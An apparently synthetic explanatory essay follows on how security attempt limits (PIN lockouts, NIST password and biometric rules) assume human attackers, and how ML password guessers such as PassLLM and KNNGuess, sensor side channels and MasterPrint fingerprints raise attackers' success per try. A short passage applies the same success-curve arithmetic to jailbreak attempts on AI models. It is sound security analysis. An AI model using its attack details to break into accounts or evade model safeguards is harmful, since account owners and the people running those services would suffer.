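# Security limits set for human attackers, and what happens when AI attackers need fewer tries

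## What a limit on attempts assumes about the attacker

Many security systems limit how often a person may try to get at what they protect, which works because a single try rarely succeeds. For example, a bank issues a card with a random four-digit personal identification number, or PIN, and the card locks after three wrong entries. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a thief who finds the card and knows nothing about its owner has 3 chances in 10,000 of guessing the right one. Websites that lock an account after repeated wrong passwords rely on the same reasoning, as do AI services that ban a user after repeated forbidden requests.

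The figure of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the PIN is random. Banks began to let customers choose their own PINs in the 1980s, and people often choose predictable ones. In *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson estimated how much this helps a thief. They had no real banking PINs, so they built a model from about 204,000 codes that iPhone users had set in a lock-screen app and a survey in which 805 bank customers described how they had picked their PINs. Almost 64% of these customers had a PIN that was close to random, most often one that a bank had assigned. But about 23% used a date, and nearly 7% used their own date of birth. A thief who knows this starts with 1234 and then tries recent years, and can improve the odds by using the date of birth on a driving licence found in the same wallet.

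| What the thief knows | Chance within three tries | Chance within six tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the PIN is random | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| How people choose PINs | 1.44% | 1.94% |
| How people choose PINs, and the owner's birth date | 5.52% | 8.23% |

The table has a six-try column because cash machines and card payments keep separate counters, so a thief with access to both can typically make six guesses. The thief's chance of success within three tries is 184 times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, even though the card and lock are the same.

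The numbers are worse in ABC's *Almost one in 10 people use the same four-digit PIN* (2025), which counted 29 million four-digit codes from leaked passwords and found that 1234, 1111 and 0000 made up 11.7% of them. These codes are passwords that happen to be four digits long, probably with duplicates, so they are a poor guide to bank PINs. Still, none of the datasets resembles the random row.

### The success curve

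An *attempt* is one try against the live target that the defender can count, such as a login, a card authorisation or a prompt to an AI model. The *attempt limit*, k, is the number of attempts a defence allows before it blocks, delays or bans. The *success curve*, S(k), is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within k attempts, so each row of the table gives two points on one curve. *Sample efficiency* is how few attempts on the live target an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success. The thief with the birth date is more sample-efficient than the thief without it. The *efficiency factor*, m, is the number of attempts the less efficient attacker needs divided by the number the more efficient attacker needs for the same chance of success.

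When the attacker is guessing a secret, the best plan is to try the likeliest value first, then the next likeliest. If the values have probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, then

S(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, applied this measure to the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. He assumed an attacker who knows the whole password distribution, so the result is an *ideal-attacker bound*, the highest success rate that any attacker with that information can reach in k attempts. The passwords provided under 10 bits of security against online guessing across many accounts, which makes them no harder to guess than one value out of roughly a thousand equally likely ones. In practice nobody sees the whole distribution, so *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on the same quantity from a sample.

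A simpler formula applies when every attempt is the same gamble repeated. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why the results of tests of AI models depend so heavily on the number of tries. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse.) If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 90 attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time, and 400 attempts about 98% of the time. When k × p is small, S(k) is close to k × p, which is why three tries at 1 in 10,000 give a chance of about 3 in 10,000.

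The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, that the attacker learns nothing from a failure, and that every target is equally hard. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. It doesn't fully describe PIN guessing either. A guesser never repeats a wrong PIN, so 10,000 tries make success certain, where the formula gives 63%. The results depart from the formula sooner when a thief knows people's habits, because the thief tries the most likely PINs first. A curve fitted to 1.44% at three tries would predict 2.9% at six, but the table gives 1.94%. If an attacker instead learns from failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and a formula fitted to the first few will underestimate the risk.

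### The bargain with honest users

Defenders can't set k to 1, the strictest limit on attackers, because honest users mistype their passwords. In *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords*, Bohuk, Islam and colleagues (2022) monitored 34 million login requests at two universities and found that, at one of them, 30% of all failed requests came from account owners mistyping their passwords.

So a lower limit protects more accounts from attackers but locks out more legitimate owners. *DALock* (2020) measures this tradeoff in simulations with real password data. In one simulation, a ten-try limit let an attacker into 1% of accounts, while a three-try limit locked the owners out of 4% of accounts that nobody was attacking.

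Anyone who sets a limit of k attempts also makes an assumption about p, the attacker's chance of success per try, usually without writing it down. Suppose a bank accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief gets into a stolen card, and allows three tries. The limit keeps the risk that low only if p is below about 1 in 3,000. A random PIN easily meets that condition. But a thief who knows how people choose PINs has an average chance of about 1 in 208 per try over the first three tries, which is roughly fourteen times too high.

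The gap is larger for passwords. Florencio, Herley and Coskun (2007) argued in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?* that with a three-strikes rule, a password of about 20 bits is enough to make guessing against a single account unrealistic. Twenty bits means a p of about one in a million, while Bonneau's figure of under 10 bits means about one in a thousand or higher.

The origin of the three-attempt limit is surprisingly hard to trace. In *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Traffic at an Authentication Server*, Herley and Schechter note that there has been little formal analysis of how well three-strikes rules work. Existing studies mostly find three too strict. Brostoff and Sasse (2003) proposed ten in *Ten Strikes and You're Out* and, according to Herley and Schechter, found that the change would have a negligible effect on security. A simulation study, *You Have Three Tries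 Before Lockout*, also concluded that three "might well be too stringent". These conclusions may well have been sensible, but the finding of a negligible effect depends on p and holds only as long as p stays the same.

Some defences give each request a risk or match score and change their decision when it crosses a set value, the *score cutoff*. Choosing that value also requires an assumption about how much of the traffic is malicious. Herley and Schechter give the example of a failed login that used one of the 100 most common passwords. Suppose this describes 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of honest ones, which makes it 190 times as common among malicious requests. If half of all traffic is malicious, the odds that such a request is an attack are 190 to 1. If only 1% is malicious, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, and about a third of the requests blocked by this rule come from honest users.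 Herley and Schechter expect the malicious share at a real service to vary that widely, because attackers gain and lose resources and deliberately change their methods. An attacker's overall chance of success depends on both the cutoff, which largely determines how likely each attempt is to get through, and the attempt limit, which determines how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Volume, information and learning

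An attacker can beat a limit by making more attempts, by knowing more about the target, or by learning more from each attempt. Lowering the limit works much better against some of these methods than others.

Guessing at high volume works because the limit usually counts failures per account. Herley and Schechter call an attack on a few chosen accounts depth-first, and one that spreads its guesses over very many accounts breadth-first. A three-strikes rule stops depth-first guessing but does little against breadth-first guessing. Herley and Schechter put an attacker's success rate at about 0.1% per guess in the best case. At that rate, one guess at each of ten million accounts opens about ten thousand of them, and no account records more than one failure. The chance of losing any particular account is unchanged. Defenders can also count failures per internet address, which helps until the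 attacker rents a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to Herley and Schechter, many attackers have access to millions of addresses, and honest users share a lot of them.

An attacker who has information about the victim, such as the birth date in the wallet, is more likely to succeed from the first attempt. A fix that works against one attacker can do little against a better-informed one. Bonneau and colleagues calculated that if banks refused the 100 most common PINs, the chance of guessing a PIN within three tries would fall from 1.44% to 0.12% for a thief who knows only general habits, but only from 5.52% to 5.11% for a thief who has the birth date.

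Machines can supply information that no pickpocket would have. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (2016) trained a classifier to work out which digit a person was typing from the readings of the phone's own sensors. With one classifier for many users, it named the right digit 70.75% of the time at the first guess and 92.06% of the time within three. Three candidates for each of four digits make 81 possible PINs, and 0.9206⁴ is about 72%, against 0.81% for a random guesser with 81 tries. Eighty-one is far more than an iPhone permits; it stops at ten, as Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) note in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*. But the same arithmetic gives about 25% for a single try, and no usable limit is lower than one. (Both figures assume that mistakes on the four digits are independent of each other, which may flatter the attack or undersell it.)

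Learning from each try is harder to isolate, and the clearest demonstration involves passwords. In *Multi-armed bandit approach to password guessing*, Murray and Malone (2020) imagined an attacker who has leaked password lists from several websites but does not know which list best resembles the target site. The attacker's program tries one password on every account and counts how many open. It uses that count to re-estimate what share of the target's passwords resembles each list, then picks the next password with the highest estimated probability. In 100 rounds against 10,000 simulated accounts, the program broke into 795, compared with 870 for a guesser who knew the perfect order from the start. In a separate test on 1,000 accounts, one round with the password 123456 was enough to point to the right list.

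The setting favoured the attacker, since Murray and Malone drew the simulated accounts from the same lists the program held. The program also needed many attempts to learn, as a hundred rounds against 10,000 accounts is close to a million attempts. An attacker limited to one account, and told only yes or no, learns little from a failure except that one password is wrong. Defences that return more than yes or no reveal more. A low k is useful against an attacker that learns from its attempts, because it has nothing to learn from when it makes the first ones.

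### Practice off the target

A *learned attacker* is an attack program that uses a model, trained on data or on earlier attempts, to choose its next attempt. It can do most of that training on leaked data, a copy of the target system or a similar system, without using any of the attempts the target allows.

Password-guessing programs are trained on leaked passwords. PassGPT, a language model trained only on such leaks, guessed roughly 20% more previously unseen passwords than PassGAN, an earlier neural guesser. *PassGPT+* (2026) starts from a foundation model, a large model already trained on general data, and significantly outperforms PassGPT. Its training on ordinary language seems to help it predict how people make up passwords. The gains are smaller in the first few guesses, which are the ones that matter under a limit on attempts. *MoPE* (2025), which trains separate expert models for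 differently structured passwords, beat the best previous system by 5.49% to 9.27% at 100 and 1,000 guesses. That improvement is modest compared with what a thief gains from knowing a victim's birth date. If earlier guessers were already close to the ideal-attacker bound, more training could add little, because only information about the individual can raise that bound.

Practicing on a copy can take very little effort. iPhones warn users who choose one of 274 easily guessed four-digit PINs, but Apple does not publish the list. Markert and colleagues recovered it from their own iPhone. The phone does not limit entries during set-up, when the owner first chooses a PIN, so they connected a small computer that acted as a keyboard, photographed the screen after each entry and checked for the warning. Testing all 10,000 PINs took about nine hours. Someone who steals a different iPhone can then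 skip the PINs its owner was warned against and use all ten permitted guesses on common PINs that are not on the list, because entries on the first phone do not count toward the stolen phone's limit.

Sample efficiency counts only live attempts because a limit of ten attempts does not restrict preparation. An attacker who needs millions of leaked passwords, or weeks with a test device, can still be extremely sample-efficient if they then need only a few live attempts.

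### Whom the limits had in mind

"Calibrated on human attackers" means different things for different defences. For PINs, it has often meant an attacker who guesses at random. *When Human cognitive modeling meets PINs* (2018) describes this as the online attacker that most earlier research on PIN systems studied. For fingerprint and face recognition, it means the zero-effort impostor, a person who presents their own finger or face against someone else's record with no preparation. Fraud scores are based on past fraud committed by people. AI models have often been tested against red teams, people who have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

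*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current safeguards against the misuse of AI agents all depend on assumptions about attackers' resources and capabilities, and that these assumptions become less reliable as the agents improve and spread. That seems right, but different limits assume different attackers. A limit based on random guessing was too generous long before AI models existed, because a thief who knows that 1234 is a popular PIN can guess better than chance. When a limit is based on a good human red team, which may be very capable but slow, the assumption most at risk is how many attempts an attacker would have the patience to make.

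## Password lockout counts

The United States government has published advice on password attempts since at least 1985, and has usually given its reasons. Those reasons show which kind of attacker each limit was meant to stop.

### Three tries in 1985

The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set password rules for federal agencies in *Password Usage* (FIPS 112, 1985). The binding part of the standard left the number of attempts to each system's security officer. In an appendix, the Bureau said that users need more than one attempt because they make mistakes, and that three should be adequate for typical users. It gave no calculation for this number. It also recommended a pause of several seconds after a wrong entry, so that a machine could not try passwords at high speed.

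Another appendix contains a sample purchasing specification for a password system. Users get three attempts, then have to wait at least 15 seconds for three more. After three failed sets, or nine wrong passwords, within five minutes, a message appears on the operator's console and a bell rings until someone acknowledges it. The specification therefore depends on a human operator to respond.

The Bureau did provide a formula, but for choosing the length of a password:

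P = L × R / S

Here P is the probability that an attacker guesses a password during the password's lifetime L, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. In the worked example, an attacker guesses nonstop over a 300-baud connection, which allows 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. The password needs nine random letters to keep P at one in a million for a year.

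The formula works only if every possible password is equally likely. The Bureau knew this was untrue of passwords people make up, which it called "particularly easy to guess". The appendix with the formula recommends that machines generate all passwords, but the standard itself still let users choose their own.

### A cap on the odds in 2006

NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006) capped the attacker's chance of success over the whole life of a password and let each agency work out how many attempts that allowed. The cap was 1 in 1,024 at the lowest of four security levels and 1 in 16,384 at the next. It applied to an attacker who knew the username but had no prior knowledge of the password.

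To turn a probability into a number of attempts, Burr and colleagues had to estimate how hard passwords are to guess. They said they did "not have much data on the passwords users choose", so they used Claude Shannon's measurements of how predictable English text is. They counted 4 bits for the first character of a password and 2 bits for each of the next seven. They added 6 bits if the site required capitals and symbols, and up to 6 more if it rejected dictionary words. An eight-character password under both rules comes to 30 bits, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2³⁰ values. Dividing 2³⁰ by 2¹⁴ (16,384) gives 2¹⁶, so the site could tolerate about 65,000 wrong guesses. Their example site locks an account for 24 hours after six failures and makes users change passwords every two years. An attacker therefore gets 4,380 guesses for each password, which seems comfortably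 safe.

The 30-bit estimate measures the average difficulty of guessing a password, but an attacker with few guesses starts with the easiest passwords. Burr and colleagues described this attacker, and at the second level they added a rule that at most 1 user in 1,024 could have the most common password. A site could meet both the estimate and this rule, yet a single guess at the most common password could still succeed 1 time in 1,024, which is sixteen times the cap of 1 in 16,384.

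### One hundred tries in 2025

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (2025) goes back to a fixed count. A service may allow no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account before it disables the password or device being used. Agencies may set a lower limit, and fingerprint and face recognition have separate limits.

NIST says it weighed the likelihood of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. Its example is 100 attempts against a random six-digit code, such as the one-time codes an app generates. There are a million possible codes, so 100 attempts succeed about 0.01% of the time. The calculation is sound for random codes, but the same 100-attempt cap applies to passwords that people choose, and NIST gives no equivalent figure for those.

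The limit counts only consecutive failures, and NIST advises services to disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully. If the owner logs in every day and nothing else raises an alarm, an attacker can make 99 tries a day, or about 36,000 a year. Against random six-digit codes, that raises the chance of success from 0.01% to about 3.5%. The 2006 caps did not have this gap because they covered the whole life of the password.

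Many websites are less strict. *Pass2Edit*, a 2023 paper on password guessing, cites a finding that 65% of top sites use measures such as rate limits and lockouts, which suggests that about a third do not. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, by Li and Wang, cites earlier research showing that ten of the most popular sites allowed between 120 and 1,440 login attempts a day.

### What guessers achieve in 100 tries

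Two recent guessing programs give a measure of what 100 attempts are worth to an attacker who knows something about the victim.

In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025), Zou, An and Wang built PassLLM by fine-tuning existing language models, such as Llama and Mistral, on passwords. One version generates guesses from personal details about the victim. In experiments on 11 real password datasets, it guessed 12.54% to 31.63% of common users' passwords within 100 tries.

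Li and Wang's program, KNNGuess (2026), starts from one of the victim's old passwords, leaked from another site. Suppose that password is Shark0301. The victim's password elsewhere might be a small edit, such as shark03, or a looser relative, such as Bear03. KNNGuess writes each guess one character at a time, and at each step it combines predictions from different sources:

- A neural network trained on pairs of passwords belonging to the same person predicts the next character from the old password and the characters written so far. This prediction gets half the weight.
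- The program looks up the 32 most similar situations in a store built from the training pairs, and checks which character came next in each. This gets 40% of the weight.
- A similar lookup that considers only the current run of letters or digits gets the remaining 10%.

The program keeps the most probable complete passwords, then mixes in popular ones such as 123456.

Li and Wang matched accounts by email address across 12 leaked collections, with 4.8 billion passwords in total, to find people who appeared in more than one. In one test, they trained the program KNNGuess on people with accounts at LinkedIn and Twitter, then used it to guess other people's passwords at MathWay, an education site, from their LinkedIn passwords. Within 100 tries, it succeeded for 25.40% of common users and 10.26% of "security-savvy" users, who were mostly customers of a web-hosting company and tend to be website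 administrators. Both figures leave out everyone who had used exactly the same password on both sites.

| Attacker | Success within 100 tries | Multiple of 0.01% | Multiple of 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassLLM, lowest result | 12.54% | 1,254 | 128 |
| PassLLM, highest result | 31.63% | 3,163 | 324 |
| KNNGuess, common users | 25.40% | 2,540 | 260 |
| KNNGuess, security-savvy users | 10.26% | 1,026 | 105 |

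The table shows how much risk remains at a site that follows the attempt limit once an attacker has the sort of data that leaks routinely provide. It doesn't show that anyone broke the rules of 2006 or 2025. The 0.01% is for random codes, and NIST never claimed that passwords were as strong. The cap of 1 in 1,024 was for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the password, which excludes someone who has the victim's old one.

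With 10 tries, KNNGuess still succeeded for 19.72% of common users and 5.91% of security-savvy ones. Cutting the limit from 100 to 10 would therefore reduce the risk by only 22% for common users and 42% for security-savvy ones, compared with 90% for a random code. No limit would bring the risk for common users below 1 in 1,024. If ten guesses succeed 19.72% of the time, at least one of them must succeed about 2% of the time, and the attacker can make that guess first.

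People who reuse a password without changing it are worse off, since the attacker needs only one try. Their accounts were 5% to 34% of the matched accounts in Li and Wang's tests. With these accounts included, KNNGuess got into 42.98% of common users' accounts within 10 tries and 47.10% within 100.

Four-digit PINs have a similar gap. NIST allows them for unlocking a security device that the user holds, though it recommends six digits, and permits at most 10 consecutive failures. Ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeed 0.1% of the time. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) reports a 14% success rate within ten guesses for an attacker who knows nothing about the individual, 140 times as high. The rate for bank cards is probably much lower, since Bonneau and colleagues' model gave 1.94% in six tries.

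### How much of the gain is learning?

Unlike a random guesser, an attacker with PassLLM or KNNGuess has information about the victim and a program that has learned how people make passwords. Both programs do all their learning in advance and don't adjust to wrong guesses on the live account.

Li and Wang's comparison lets us separate the two, because they gave several programs the same leaked password and counted the successes within 100 tries.

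| Program | Year | How it works | Common users | Security-savvy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TarGuess-II | 2016 | Statistics on how people edit parts of a password | 20.92% | 7.06% |
| Pass2Path | 2019 | Neural network that predicts a series of edits | 15.28% | 6.04% |
| PassBERT | 2023 | Neural network that predicts an edit for each character | 13.39% | 7.03% |
| Pass2Edit | 2023 | Neural network that sees the result of each edit before the next | 23.46% | 9.67% |
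| PointerGuess | 2024 | Neural network that copies or generates characters | 22.12% | 8.58% |
| KNNGuess | 2026 | Neural network with a store of examples | 25.40% | 10.26% |

Ten years of progress in machine learning raised the success rate of password guessing against common users from 20.92% to 25.40%, a relative gain of about 21%. The relative gain against security-savvy users was 45%. Most of the success comes from having the leaked password, since a 2016 program that used no neural network could already exploit it well.

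The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Pass2Path, PassBERT and PointerGuess had no separate list of popular passwords and the others did. In four of the tests, Li and Wang gave every program such a list, and KNNGuess beat TarGuess-II by 32%. Without lists for any program, it won by 56%. The size of the learning gain therefore depends on the setup, but it stays well below a doubling. There is also little independent checking, since Ding Wang of Nankai University is an author of PassLLM and of four of the six programs in the table.

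The same gain is much larger when measured in guesses. KNNGuess reached 19.72% after 10 guesses and 25.40% after 100. If its success rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of guesses, it needs about 16 to reach the 20.92% that TarGuess-II reached with 100. That makes the efficiency factor m about 6, and the figures for security-savvy users give a similar value. A site that had set a limit of 100 based on TarGuess-II would have to lower it to about 16 to keep the same risk. The gain is larger in guesses because each extra guess adds little to the success rate by then, so even a small increase takes many more guesses.

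More information about the victim can have a larger effect. Zou, Wang and Duan studied attackers who pick up hints about a password, for instance by watching someone type it. For an attacker who already has personal details, learning the password's length raises the success rate within ten guesses by a relative 47% to 82%. Learning one character as well generally doubles the success rate, to between 7% and 29%. An attacker who has the same hints and a leaked password from another of the victim's accounts succeeds 33% to 73% of the time.

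AI may also make personal details easier to gather. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) suggests that language models could gather these details by themselves, for example from social media, and also model the passwords that people with those details tend to choose. PassLLM does only the modeling. If gathering the details becomes easy too, attackers could use them against ordinary accounts that nobody would have bothered to research by hand.

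In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that language models were poor at guessing passwords. They gave three models a profile of each user, with details such as name, birth date and hobbies, and asked for ten likely passwords. The best model succeeded for 1.34% of users, compared with 17% to 31% for traditional methods. The 1.34% counts guesses that matched when capitals and symbols were ignored, and none of the lists contained an exact match.

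The study by Rehman and colleagues is weak evidence of what a serious attacker could do. Their models had about a billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards, and no training on passwords. The 20,000 users were synthetic, so the test can't show how well any method guesses passwords that real people choose. The paper also reports inconsistent results, such as scores of 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text for the same rule-based method. The study does support their narrower conclusion that fluency in ordinary language isn't enough without training on leaked passwords, which PassLLM had.

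### The ideal-attacker bound

Learning can't raise a guesser's chance of success in k guesses above the ideal-attacker bound, B(k), which is the combined probability of the k most likely passwords. The chance that k different guesses include the right password is the sum of their probabilities, and no other k passwords have a larger sum than the k most likely ones. Reacting to failures doesn't help, because a wrong guess leaves the order of the remaining passwords unchanged. This limit applies to any method, including a future AI system, as long as the login page reveals only whether a guess was right.

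If the attacker has a clue, such as a birth date or an old password, each password has a new probability given that clue, and the bound becomes the sum of the k largest of those. Averaged over all clues, the new bound can't be lower than B(k), because the attacker could always ignore the clue and use the old list. It is often much higher. For example, if there are four equally likely passwords, two used only by cat owners and two only by dog owners, one guess succeeds 25% of the time, and training can't improve on that. An attacker who finds out which pet the victim has will succeed 50% of the time.

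The best possible success rate is fairly well known for attackers who have no information about the target. Bonneau's figure of under 10 bits for Yahoo passwords implies that ten guesses succeed at least about 1% of the time, roughly ten times the 2006 cap of 1 in 1,024. An attacker can get close to the best possible rate by counting how often each password appears in a sample and guessing the most common ones first. Murray and Malone, who built the guesser that learns from its hits, also proved that this method's success rate converges to the best possible rate as the sample grows.

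Suppose an attacker guesses the k most popular passwords in a sample, and the sample is large enough that, for any set of k passwords, the share of the sample that uses them is within ε of the true share. The attacker's guesses have at least as large a share of the sample as the k passwords that are truly most popular, whose true share is B(k). Converting from true shares to sample shares and back lowers the total by at most ε each way, so the attacker's success rate is at least B(k) − 2ε. As the sample grows, ε shrinks towards zero. The sample must come from the same population as the target, so passwords from a gaming site help an attacker approach B(k) for that site, but a bank's customers may choose differently.

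Counting how often people use each password doesn't help an attacker exploit a personal clue, such as the victim's old password. Perhaps only one person ever used Shark0301, so there are no other cases to count, and the guesser has to generalise from how other people changed other passwords. A trained model should help most with this, and PassLLM's results fit that expectation. It beat the best earlier program by 2.87% to 17.07% without information about the victim, and by 15.10% to 45.98% with personal details. These are relative gains, so even at the top of the range the earlier program achieved over two thirds of PassLLM's success rate. The gain with an old password alone was smaller, at 6.31% to 13.87%.

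Nobody knows how high the bound is for an attacker with personal clues. A program can stop improving before it reaches the bound. Li and Wang found that Pass2Edit and PointerGuess stopped benefiting from more data at around 5 million training pairs, while KNNGuess was still improving at 50 million. The earlier programs stopped improving because of their own limitations, and the old passwords still held information they couldn't use. It is therefore safer to treat 25.40% as the minimum that a good attacker can achieve in those tests.

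### Old leaks and new rules

These results may apply only to older passwords. Eight of Li and Wang's ten single-site leaks date from 2016 or earlier, and the strictest length rule in their tests was eight characters. NIST now requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only thing protecting an account. It also requires services to check new passwords against a blocklist of common and compromised ones, and prohibits security questions such as the name of a first pet.

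This is a good reply as far as the exact percentages go. The 25.40% can't be carried over to a site with a 15-character minimum, and the true figure there may be much lower, because few of the popular passwords that guessers rely on are that long. Banning security questions also closes off another route for an attacker with personal information, although it doesn't make the passwords harder to guess.

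Blocklists work less well against an attacker who has a victim's old password, because the attacker makes a different list of guesses for each victim and no blocklist of reasonable size can cover them all. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, blocklists are mainly meant to stop very common passwords that an attacker might guess before the attempt limit takes effect. NIST advises against very long lists, on the grounds that the limit already stops attackers who would need more guesses. This assumes that every attacker works from roughly the same list. Lockouts that penalise popular guesses more heavily have the same problem.

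Li and Wang's results allow a rough estimate of how much a blocklist would help. Of the passwords that KNNGuess guessed correctly, about 80% were edits of the victim's old password and 18% were popular ones. If the same shares hold at 100 guesses, blocking every popular password would reduce the success rate against common users from 25.40% to about 21%, provided that the affected users switched to passwords KNNGuess couldn't guess.

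A 15-character minimum might not make passwords much harder to guess. NIST notes that people respond to password rules in very predictable ways. Someone who wanted "password" and has to add a capital and a number is likely to choose "Password1", or "Password1!" if the site also requires a symbol. A 15-character minimum could lead to similar habits, such as typing an old password twice or adding a familiar date. It also does little to stop people from using one long password everywhere with a different final digit. KNNGuess exploits that habit, but Li and Wang had no site with such a long minimum to test it on.

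The new rules also take time to spread, since they bind US federal agencies but are optional for other organisations. NIST accepts eight-character passwords if the user must also present something else, such as a code from a phone, because guessing the password is then not enough to get in. According to surveys cited by Zou, Wang and Duan, only 27% to 34% of small and medium-sized businesses have adopted this kind of protection, and about 60% of users still rely on passwords for their personal accounts.

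## Match thresholds in fingerprint and face recognition

A password is either right or wrong, but two scans of the same finger always differ, because the owner presses a little harder or touches a different part of the sensor. A fingerprint or face matcher therefore measures how alike two samples are. It turns each sample into a template, a compact numerical description. Many fingerprint templates list the points where ridges end or split, and the ridge's direction at each. For faces, a neural network turns a photo into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for photos of the same person. The matcher compares the new template with the one stored when the owner enrolled, gives the pair a similarity score, and accepts the person if the score is above a set threshold.

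A higher cutoff rejects more strangers but also rejects the owner more often. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between two samples from one person that it rejects. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, measured both for Amazon's commercial face-comparison service, which scores each pair of photos from 0 to 100. They compared photos of 8,192 people with one another to find the cutoff that produces each false match rate, then applied those cutoffs to pairs of photos of the same person.

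| False match rate | Score cutoff | Same person rejected, ordinary photos | Same person rejected, photos from different ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.9 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45.0 | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68.7 | 0.3% | 6.3% |

These false match rates describe zero-effort impostors, who don't prepare. Testers use this measure partly because it is easy to run and repeat. They don't have to invent an attack, and photos of 8,192 people provide more than 33 million pairs of different people. Another reason, according to Paik and Hwang, is that someone attacking a real system usually doesn't know how the matcher works, has no access to the enrolled photo, and finds out only whether each of a few attempts succeeded. Most published attacks need more than that, so the field came to treat the zero-effort rate as the practical level of security.

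### NIST's limits

NIST's 2025 rules, which cap password failures at 100, set separate limits for biometrics. The false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group, measured against impostors who present their own face or fingerprint without trying to imitate the user. After five consecutive failures, or ten if the system adequately detects fake samples, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with fake-sample detection, it must turn biometrics off and offer another method if one is available.

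At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a zero-effort impostor has about a 0.1% chance of matching in ten tries and about a 1% chance in 100. The delays add only 45 minutes to those 100 tries. This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, which is wrong for a person who keeps presenting the same face, since a face that fails once will probably fail again. The arithmetic works well for ten different faces. When Paik and Hwang tried ten random faces against Amazon's matcher at this false match rate, the faces matched 0.098% of the people in one dataset and 0.111% in another.

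NIST also allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device and recommends that the comparison take place on the device the person is using. An attacker then has to steal a phone before making any attempts, which makes spreading guesses over millions of accounts hard.

The picture changes if the thief has a copy of the owner's finger or face. NIST recommends that testing show an acceptance rate below 7% for such fakes, which is 700 times the false match rate it allows. If ten tries at 7% were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

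1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

The tries are probably not independent here either, because 7% is an average. Perhaps 7% of fakes work every time and the rest never work, in which case the chance of success is still 7% after ten tries. Real fakes probably fall somewhere in between. But an attacker who changes the angle or makes a better copy after each rejection can improve with practice, so the chance could exceed 52%.

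### Fingerprints that match many people

Some attackers have no copy of the owner's finger but can choose a fingerprint that resembles many people's, much as someone guessing a PIN might try 1234 first. In *MasterPrint* (2017), Roy, Memon and Ross showed that such prints exist, at least for the small sensors on phones, which capture only part of a finger. They defined a MasterPrint as one that matches at least 4% of the other prints in a random batch. According to NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, they found an average of 92 in each batch of 800 partial prints, but only one among 800 full prints. A partial print has fewer distinctive features, so chance resemblances are more common.

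Roy and colleagues then built synthetic prints that matched even more people. In their main result, quoted in Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), they used five prints and five attempts at a false match rate of 0.1%. They matched 26.46% of users in one dataset and 65.20% in another, which came from only 100 people.

Ordinary prints would have achieved part of that success, because each attempt is compared with many stored impressions. People rarely touch a small sensor in the same place twice, so a phone stores several partial impressions of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. The first dataset had 12 impressions per finger and the second had about 80. Five attempts against 80 impressions make 400 comparisons, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, five ordinary prints would match about 33% of users. The last column of this table also applies this calculation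 to later studies.

| Attack | False match rate | Tries | Stored impressions | People matched | Expected from ordinary prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasterPrints, first dataset | 0.1% | 5 | 12 | 26.46% | 5.8% |
| MasterPrints, second dataset | 0.1% | 5 | about 80 | 65.20% | 33% |
| Improved MasterPrints (2018) | 0.01% | 5 | 12 | 17.50% | 0.6% |
| DeepMasterPrint | 0.1% | 1 | 12 | 22.50% | 1.2% |
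| DeepMasterPrint | 0.01% | 1 | 12 | 1.11% | 0.12% |

The most striking figure, 65%, therefore reflects the smallest advantage over ordinary prints, roughly a factor of two. *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates* (Roy, Memon and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest advantage, a factor of about 29. Its better search methods reached 17.5% at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate that NIST now requires, compared with 4.72% for the earlier method under the same conditions.

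They also adapted the success curve for guessed passwords to biometrics. A password guess can be right for only one password, but a print can match many people, and several prints can match the same person. So each new print counts only the people whom none of the earlier prints matched:

S(k) = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ,

where nⱼ is the share of people whom print j is the first to match. An attacker should therefore choose prints that work well as a set. Five near-copies of the best print would add almost nothing to it. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) develops ways of designing such a set together.

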